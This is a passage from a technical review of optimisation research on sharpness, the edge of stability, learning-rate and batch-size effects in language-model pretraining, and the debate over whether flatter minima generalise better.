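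Two of the five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used WSD. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate started to fall. This suggests that the falling learning rate, more than the number of tokens, drove the rise in sharpness in OLMo-2. Rofin and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that rounding a model's parameters to lower precision does more damage after the learning rate has decayed, as expected if the loss had become sharper.

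Their one direct test failed to reproduce the effect. They resumed SmolLM3 3B from a late checkpoint and trained it for 2,000 steps, either at a constant learning rate or with a linear decay to zero over the last 1,000. Estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it, and they do not claim to have shown causation. Controlled experiments show that cutting the learning rate makes sharpness rise in small networks, but for models with billions of parameters the evidence is still only that the two changes happen at the same time.

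### Testing for the edge by simulation

Cai and colleagues use mean-square stability to define the stability limit for training with noisy batches, and they tested whether training was at that limit at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs. The models were GPT-style, with 43, 104, 344 or 787 million parameters. Most runs used AdamW on FineWeb, with a WSD schedule of 4% warmup and 20% decay.

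They use the same test as for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, simulating training on quadratic approximations of the batch losses. For AdamW, they freeze the per-parameter step sizes at the checkpoint and simulate 25 or 50 steps, with the same sequence of batches at every learning rate. They also add the same amount of upward curvature in every direction, just enough to cancel the most negative curvature. A simulation counts as diverging when the parameters' rescaled distance from the checkpoint reaches 100,000.

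The critical factor is the lowest learning rate that causes divergence, divided by the learning rate used in training. Cai and colleagues count a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if this factor is between 0.9 and 1.1. In one example, simulations at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate stayed bounded, while one at 1.2 times that rate diverged.

The simulations are short, so they can miss a mild instability. An oscillation that grows by 10% per step becomes only about 117 times larger in 50 steps. Freezing the step sizes is also a rough approximation here. With β₂ = 0.95, AdamW averages squared gradients over roughly 20 steps, so in real training the step sizes could change noticeably within the simulated period.

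### The edge of convexity

Without the added curvature, the simulation would diverge at every learning rate. Suppose the largest preconditioned curvature is at Adam's threshold, 38/η, and the most negative is a tenth of that size, −3.8/η. With β₁ = 0.9, a displacement along the negative direction grows by about 77% per step. Halving the learning rate reduces the growth to 48% per step but does not stop it. The real network remains stable, so its loss must deviate from the quadratic approximation before the displacement gets very large.

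Cai and colleagues call this condition the edge of convexity: the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, but the ratio of the most negative to the largest positive one is small in magnitude, with a limit of 0.1. The criterion held at 79 of the 90 checkpoints they tested in the three larger models at the three lowest peak learning rates. Their abstract says that the edge of convexity always appears in pretraining, which is true of the runs as a whole but not of every checkpoint.

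The Hessian's most negative eigenvalue is harder to estimate than its largest. Suppose one batch has curvatures of −1 and 1 in two directions, and another has 1 and −1. Each batch has a minimum of −1, but their average has no negative curvature. In the language models, the steepest direction was nearly the same from batch to batch, but the directions of most negative curvature were almost perpendicular. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply a vector by the Hessian of a fresh batch at each step, so that curvature specific to one batch tends to average out. They then search for the smallest added curvature that stops the vector from growing.

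At a checkpoint where this search gave an added curvature of 408, they also ran the simulation with 0 and 600. The sharp transition between bounded and diverging runs was missing at 0 but still visible at 600, so the test does not depend on an exact estimate. The added curvature makes the quadratics steeper, and according to their error bound for an idealized version of the test, this could shift the estimated critical rate by roughly 10% in the 38/η example.

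Rare tokens also inflate the preconditioned curvature, because Adam's average of their squared gradients is tiny and Adam divides by that average. To limit this effect, Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removed every test sequence that contained one of 72 rare tokens. These choices make the measurements cleaner but leave out a source of curvature that may matter more in models with larger vocabularies.

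### How often training is at the edge

For the three larger models, Cai and colleagues tried eight peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.04 and tested ten checkpoints from the constant phase of each run.

| Parameters | Lower peak rates | Critical factor 0.9 to 1.2 | Higher peak rates | Critical factor below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | up to 0.01 | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 0.02 and above | 19 of 20 |
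| 344 million | up to 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 0.01 and above | 26 of 30 |
| 787 million | up to 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 0.0025 and above | 44 of 50 |

At the lower peak learning rates, training was usually close to the estimated limit. About 60% of those checkpoints were at the edge of stability by the stricter criterion of 0.9 to 1.1.

At higher rates, training exceeded the estimated critical learning rate without diverging. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated critical rate was about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse. Exceeding the critical rate is not always harmful, since the best peak rate for the 787-million-parameter model, 0.0025, was already above the estimate. Relying on this test alone would have led to too low a learning rate for that model.

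It is unclear what keeps the loss under control so far beyond the limit. The self-stabilizing oscillation and AdamW's step sizes, which shrink when gradients grow, could both help, but the simulation leaves them out.

### The batch-size threshold

The 43-million-parameter model did not stay at the edge of stability when Cai and colleagues trained it with their smallest batch size. They used batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. With the two larger sizes, the critical factor stayed near 1 for most of training. With 256 sequences, it was near 1 only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, no simulated learning rate caused divergence. The 100-million-parameter runs of Kalra and colleagues, which did reach the threshold, used about a million tokens per step, similar to the largest of these batches.

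This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano, in which batch sharpness reached 2/η over a range of batch sizes. The two tests define the edge differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues also scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the run with 256 sequences used a rate of about 0.0014 instead of 0.002, and they adjusted weight decay and β₂. A lower learning rate would move training away from the edge even if the batch size had no effect.

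They next compared the threshold with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little further benefit. For each of five text datasets, they trained the 43-million-parameter model with a range of batch sizes. They estimated two values:

- The edge-of-stability batch size is the one at which the average critical factor falls to 1.1.
- The critical batch size is the largest one whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best.

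FineWeb had the highest values of both, and OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, had the lowest. The correlation across the datasets was 0.95. With only five points, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

The batch size at which training reached the edge of stability did not match the critical batch size. It was smaller on two datasets and larger on the other three. A link between them would make sense, because noise limits progress when batches are small, so a larger batch helps. Once the batch is large enough for curvature to limit the learning rate, removing more noise should help less.

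### Leaving the edge during decay

In full-batch training on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose to the new threshold after each cut in the learning rate, but in language models it does not always do so. Cai and colleagues cut the learning rate abruptly in the middle of several runs of the 43-million-parameter model, nearly all of which had been at the edge of stability.

| Peak rate | Rate after the cut, relative to peak | Later checkpoints at the edge |
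|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3 | none |

Training returned to the edge only when the learning rate was still high after the cut. In at least one of the other runs, the model kept sharpening. In that run, the learning rate was cut to 0.6 of its peak, so an unchanged critical rate would have been 1.67 times the new learning rate. The median ratio over the later checkpoints was 1.3, so the gap had partly closed, but not enough for the run to count as back at the edge.

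During the gradual decay of a cosine schedule, the estimated critical rate also moved above the rate in use. OLMo-2 7B followed a cosine schedule for trillions of tokens, so its critical sharpness could have kept rising after the model left the edge, if it was ever there. In runs with a linear decay, negative curvature also shrank, and the ratio of the most negative to the largest curvature fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

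### Warmup and batch size in practice

Zhou and colleagues, who compared lower learning rates with larger batches in LLaMA-type models, also shortened the warmup to 16 steps in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The loss spiked and stalled around the end of the warmup, and higher peak learning rates produced bigger spikes. Over the same period, the largest Hessian eigenvalues started high and fell sharply, so a learning rate that is too high at first can become safe a little later.

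For peak learning rates between about 0.0005 and 0.004, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate. The best warmup therefore raised the learning rate by about the same amount per step, whatever the peak. This proportionality did not extend to twice the top rate in that range, where the best warmup was 1,024 steps, the same as at 0.004.

The OLMo-2 results suggest that the early fall in sharpness and progressive sharpening occur in the same run, one after the other, although Zhou and colleagues present the fall as contrary to progressive sharpening. It's unclear how much of the early fall would happen without a high learning rate. A learning rate above the stability limit can push training into flatter regions, as in the catapult effect, and with a 16-step warmup the learning rate was high almost from the beginning. A run with a tiny learning rate would help separate this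 effect from any fall that happens without it.

They also recommend increasing the batch size late in training. In their experiments, one run started with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled the batch size whenever progress slowed. It ended with nearly the same loss as a run with 7.8 million tokens per batch throughout, using about a quarter of the data. Increasing the batch size earlier used more tokens without improving the final result.

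In their experiments, increasing the batch size lowered the loss by about as much as cutting the learning rate. But Cai and colleagues found that a larger batch moved training toward the edge of stability, while a lower learning rate moved it away. Moving away from the edge therefore probably contributes little to the drop in loss during learning-rate decay.

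## Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Much of the interest in curvature comes from the idea that networks in flat regions of the loss do better on new data. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions should generalise better because they are simpler, in the sense that they take fewer bits to write down. Rounding the parameters by a distance δ along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λδ². If λ is 100 times smaller, we can round ten times more coarsely for the same rise in loss, which saves about 3.3 bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each parameter. Sharpness doesn't measure this, because it is the curvature in only one direction.

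Another argument for flatter solutions is based on the difference between training and test data. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss, but its minimum is shifted by 0.1 along one direction. The shift adds 1 to the test loss at the training minimum if the curvature in that direction is 200, but only 0.1 if the curvature is 20.

Keskar and colleagues gave the idea experimental support in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Networks trained with large batches did worse on test data and ended at sharper minima than networks trained with small batches. Some changes to large-batch training narrowed the gap in test performance, but the solutions stayed relatively sharp. This was an early sign that flatness and good generalisation might not always go together.

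Training may find flat solutions because flat minima take up more of the parameter space, an explanation that *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calls the volume hypothesis. The edge of stability gives a more definite explanation, because a larger learning rate holds sharpness at a lower level. If flat solutions generalise better, this could explain why large learning rates often improve test accuracy.

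### The same function at any sharpness

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection, which is that networks can differ greatly in sharpness while computing the same function, and so generalising equally well. In the two-weight network with output uv and target 4, the loss is zero wherever uv = 4, and the sharpness there is u² + v². The weights (2, 2), (8, 0.5) and (80, 0.05) therefore all compute the same function, but their sharpness is 8, 64.25 and about 6,400 respectively.

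The same trick works in a ReLU network. We can multiply the weights going into a hidden unit by any positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number without changing the network's output. As *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes, we can choose this number separately for each hidden unit. Part of the curvature we measure therefore comes from how the weights represent the function.

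Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 8 when uv = 4. The objection therefore disproves the claim that sharp solutions must generalise badly, but flat solutions could still generalise well. It also leaves open whether ordinary training ever reaches the rescaled solutions. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent can settle at (2, 2) but not at (8, 0.5), where the sharpness is far above the threshold of 20. This weakens the appeal to the edge of stability, because a learning rate can favour one of two solutions that make identical predictions.

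The usual reply is to use a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its size. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it corresponds to. At both (2, 2) and (8, 0.5), all four entries become 16, and the largest eigenvalue is 32.

This removes the problem for rescaling, but Transformers have other, richer symmetries. Their attention layers depend on the product of two weight matrices, so we can mix the columns of one matrix and undo the mixing in the other without changing the product. Weight-by-weight scaling does not account for these symmetries. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for Transformers has to account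 for them.

### Changing sharpness and accuracy separately

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) studied only solutions that ordinary training reaches, without artificial rescaling. Their main network was a VGG-11 without batch normalization, which they trained on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy with batches of 100 or 5,000 images. They tested dropout, which switches off random units during training, on a smaller network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows how each change affected sharpness and test accuracy.

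| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | falls | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | falls | about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | falls | falls slightly |
| Very high dropout | falls | falls |
| Batch normalization at a high learning rate | about the same | rises |

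With small batches, the results fit the flat-minima hypothesis. With large batches, sharpness still followed 2/η, as expected at the edge of stability, but the flatter solutions were no more accurate. There is also no level of sharpness below which solutions generalise well, since some large-batch runs ended with similar sharpness to small-batch runs but were much less accurate.

The third row of the table suggests a different explanation for the benefit of large learning rates, which is that they increase the effect of gradient noise. Small batches do the same. Runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate, such as 100 images at η = 0.005 and 500 at η = 0.025, reached similar accuracy at different levels of sharpness. The noise may therefore improve accuracy and lower sharpness through separate mechanisms.

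The pattern also depends on the architecture. Higher learning rates and SAM improved the accuracy of a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, even at large batch sizes. Kaur and colleagues measured only the largest eigenvalue, so their results don't rule out a link between generalisation and other measures of flatness.

### Comparing hundreds of trained models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Their main measure is the largest rise in the loss when each weight can change by up to a small fraction of its own size (0.2% for the ImageNet models). With cross-entropy loss, a network can look flatter just by becoming more confident, so they repeated the measurement with the outputs rescaled to a standard size.

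They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error across models. This is the share of all model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts a clearly positive value.

For 56 vision Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, error rates on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, yet their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

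Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, sharpness didn't predict which would do best on ImageNet. On drawings and other unusual images, the flatter models were consistently worse, probably because of the learning rate used in fine-tuning. A higher rate gives flatter solutions but also changes more of what the model learned from its much larger pretraining dataset.

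Some of these models hadn't fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. For the Transformers, one version gave a correlation of −0.68, so in 84% of pairs the flatter model had the higher test error.

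Their explanation is that the right measure depends on the data. They show this with a linear model whose coefficients are each a product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average curvature becomes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case curvature becomes the largest absolute value. Suppose two models fit the training data equally well:

| Coefficients | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
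|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The first model is flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The first is probably the better model when only a few inputs matter, and the second when all of them do, so no single measure can correctly rank the two models for both kinds of data.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often lead to sharper minima in image classifiers, and that these minima can coincide with better accuracy and robustness. It argues that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has learned. This fits the two-weight example, where the flattest solution has a sharpness of 8 for a target of 4 and 2 for a target of 1. If augmentation makes a network learn a more demanding function, representing that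 function may require more curvature.

Theory gives only limited support to the idea that flatter solutions generalise better. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) considers generalisation guarantees that cover every minimum whose Hessian eigenvalues sum to less than some limit. In its setting, any such guarantee becomes vacuous if the limit is too high.

### Opposing signals

Large steps could also affect generalisation by changing which examples a network learns. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They tracked the loss on every image and picked out the images whose loss changed most at each step.

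These images came in paired groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. When a step strengthened the link between sky and "plane", the loss fell on the first group and rose on the second, and the next step did the reverse. Because the two groups were a small part of the data, these swings barely showed in the total loss until they grew into a spike. In text, a colon can have the same effect, because either "the" or a new line often follows it.

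Sky in an image is a useful clue early in training, before the network can tell a bird from a plane. But as the network responds more strongly to sky, a small change in the weights has a larger effect on its predictions for every image with sky. This adds to progressive sharpening, and the direction in weight space that strengthens or weakens this response becomes one of the steepest.

Once the oscillation starts, it may reduce the network's reliance on the sky. With cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If p is 0.9 for examples that the sky feature helps and 0.1 for those it harms, the gradient is nine times as large for the harmed examples. To test this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed trained networks a plain block of sky colour. In a VGG-11 with batch normalization, the internal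 response grew at first, then slowly shrank during the oscillation. When the learning rate was too small to cause oscillation, the response kept growing.

A network that relies less on the background should generalise better, and they suggest this may be why gradient flow often generalises poorly. They did not test whether responding less to sky improved test accuracy, and they sorted the images into groups by eye.

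### Which examples gain at the edge

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) defined their groups before training and then changed the learning rate to see which group benefited. They trained a fully connected network with squared error to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch steps at a learning rate of η = 0.01. When sharpness reached the stability threshold of 200, they split the run into two copies. They let one continue at the edge of stability and halved the learning rate of the other, which raised its threshold to 400 and took that copy off the edge for a time.

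They tracked four groups of 50 images and compared the two runs at equal values of η times the number of steps. The third column gives the share of each group's squared gradient that lay along the top Hessian eigenvector soon after the run reached the edge.

| Group | How they chose or made it | Share along top eigenvector | Loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the average image of their class | 0.02 | off the edge |
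| Boundary points | Similar images are evenly split between classes | 0.09 | off the edge |
| Input-outliers | Typical images shifted far away from the other class | 0.68 | at the edge |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | at the edge |

The central flow explains how such a trade-off can arise. At the edge, the averaged path follows −∇L − ½σ²∇S instead of −∇L. If ℓ is the loss on one group, the extra term makes it fall faster by

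½σ²⟨∇ℓ, ∇S⟩

A group of examples gains from training at the edge of stability if the changes that lower its loss also lower the sharpness. Averaged over the whole training set, the inner product of the loss and sharpness gradients is ⟨∇L, ∇S⟩, which is negative whenever progressive sharpening is pushing the sharpness up against the stability threshold. At equal training time, the edge therefore slows learning for the average example, and some groups can gain only if others lose.

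Kwag and colleagues used alignment with the top eigenvector as a stand-in for this inner product. This measure is indirect, because the gradient of sharpness is only weakly aligned with that eigenvector. But when they computed the inner product directly, both measures gave the same leading group at 77% of checkpoints.

Two further experiments tested what a group of examples needs to gain from staying at the edge of stability. In one, they shifted the input-outliers by the same distance but in random directions, so that their gradients no longer reinforced each other. The group's influence on the top eigenvector fell tenfold, and its advantage largely disappeared. In the other, they switched to cross-entropy loss, under which an example's gradient vanishes once the network classifies it confidently. The input-outliers then lost their influence, and only the mislabelled images gained.

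Learning mislabelled images faster hardly helps on new data, so whether the edge helps depends on which examples dominate the steep direction. A preliminary test with images of cats and dogs supports this, though each result comes from a single run. The network that stayed at the edge was more robust to small changes made to test images to fool it when boundary points dominated. When more extreme input-outliers dominated, it was less robust to such changes but did better on new images shifted in the same way as the outliers.

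The trade-off also fades with more classes. On small ImageNet images, input-outliers benefited from training at the edge of stability when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group learned faster away from it. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to competition between several steep directions, and suggest tracking all of them instead of just one. Their mechanism could explain why studies of flatness disagree, but the evidence so far comes mainly from two-class problems and small networks.

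### Language models with equal loss

The flat-minima hypothesis concerns the gap between training and test loss. In language-model pretraining, that gap is usually tiny, because the model sees most of its text only once and each new batch works almost like test data. Flatness also doesn't track the loss within a run, since sharpness tends to rise as the learning rate decays and the loss drops. It is more useful to compare models with the same pretraining loss and test whether the flatter one does better on other tasks.

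In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text generated from a random grammar. They could calculate the lowest possible loss on this text, 3.196. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the models' internal features.

They trained one 235-million-parameter Transformer normally and another with an added objective meant to spoil its features without raising the pretraining loss. For comparison, they used the exact word probabilities as features, as if the model were a perfect lookup table.

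| Features from | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst features. On a third task, the normal model scored 55.7% and the spoiled one 50.2%. The normal model was also flatter, with Hessian eigenvalues that added up to 8.0, compared with 19.3 for the spoiled one. Likewise, when training continued after the loss had stopped improving, total curvature fell and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on this dataset and 4.0 on another.

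Liu and colleagues explain the continued flattening by gradient noise. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word, so its gradients stay noisy. At the minimum, the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature in that direction. In the narrowing valley described earlier, noise of this size makes the average of x² about η/2 at low learning rates. The position y along the river then changes as if training were descending (η/4)a(y), so training drifts toward wider parts of the valley even when the river is level. They prove the corresponding result for SGD with many parameters, in the limit of small learning rates.

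For a one-layer Transformer trained to predict the missing bracket in a sequence, the flattest solution provably uses a bracket count, a feature that transfers to another task. Less flat solutions can predict the bracket just as well using random features.

This is some of the better evidence for flatness because it holds the loss fixed. But it doesn't show that flatness causes the better features, since the spoiling objective changed both flatness and the features. The models were also trained with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover, and real text is too complex for models to get this close to the lowest possible loss.

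### Staying in or leaving the pretrained basin

The practical concern with training an existing model further is how much this will damage what it has already learned. Kalra and colleagues adapted critical sharpness to measure this. They compute an update from the new training data, then find the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise a different loss, such as the loss on the original pretraining text. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate. They regard the model as staying in its pretrained basin when the learning rate is below this critical value.

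One experiment started from the final pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B and varied the proportions of web text and mathematics in the new data. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for other tasks, so even a low learning rate would have raised the loss on web text. When the mix was almost all web text, mathematics and the other tasks limited the learning rate instead. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the mix allowed the highest learning rate without raising any of the losses.

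They then trained the model on one billion tokens at various mixes and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest with little web text and a high learning rate, outside the pretrained basin. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, stayed highest inside the basin. The best compromise used about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%, and a learning rate of 0.00003.

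The prediction is useful because testing each mix directly would require a separate training run. But relative critical sharpness, like ordinary critical sharpness, depends on the slope along the update as well as the curvature. It can be high because the pretraining loss has high curvature in that direction, or because the update does little to lower that loss. Both are plausible for a mix of mostly mathematics. The gain on GSM8K may also have a simpler cause, since a model that sees more mathematics at a higher learning rate should learn more of it, whatever the shape of the basin.
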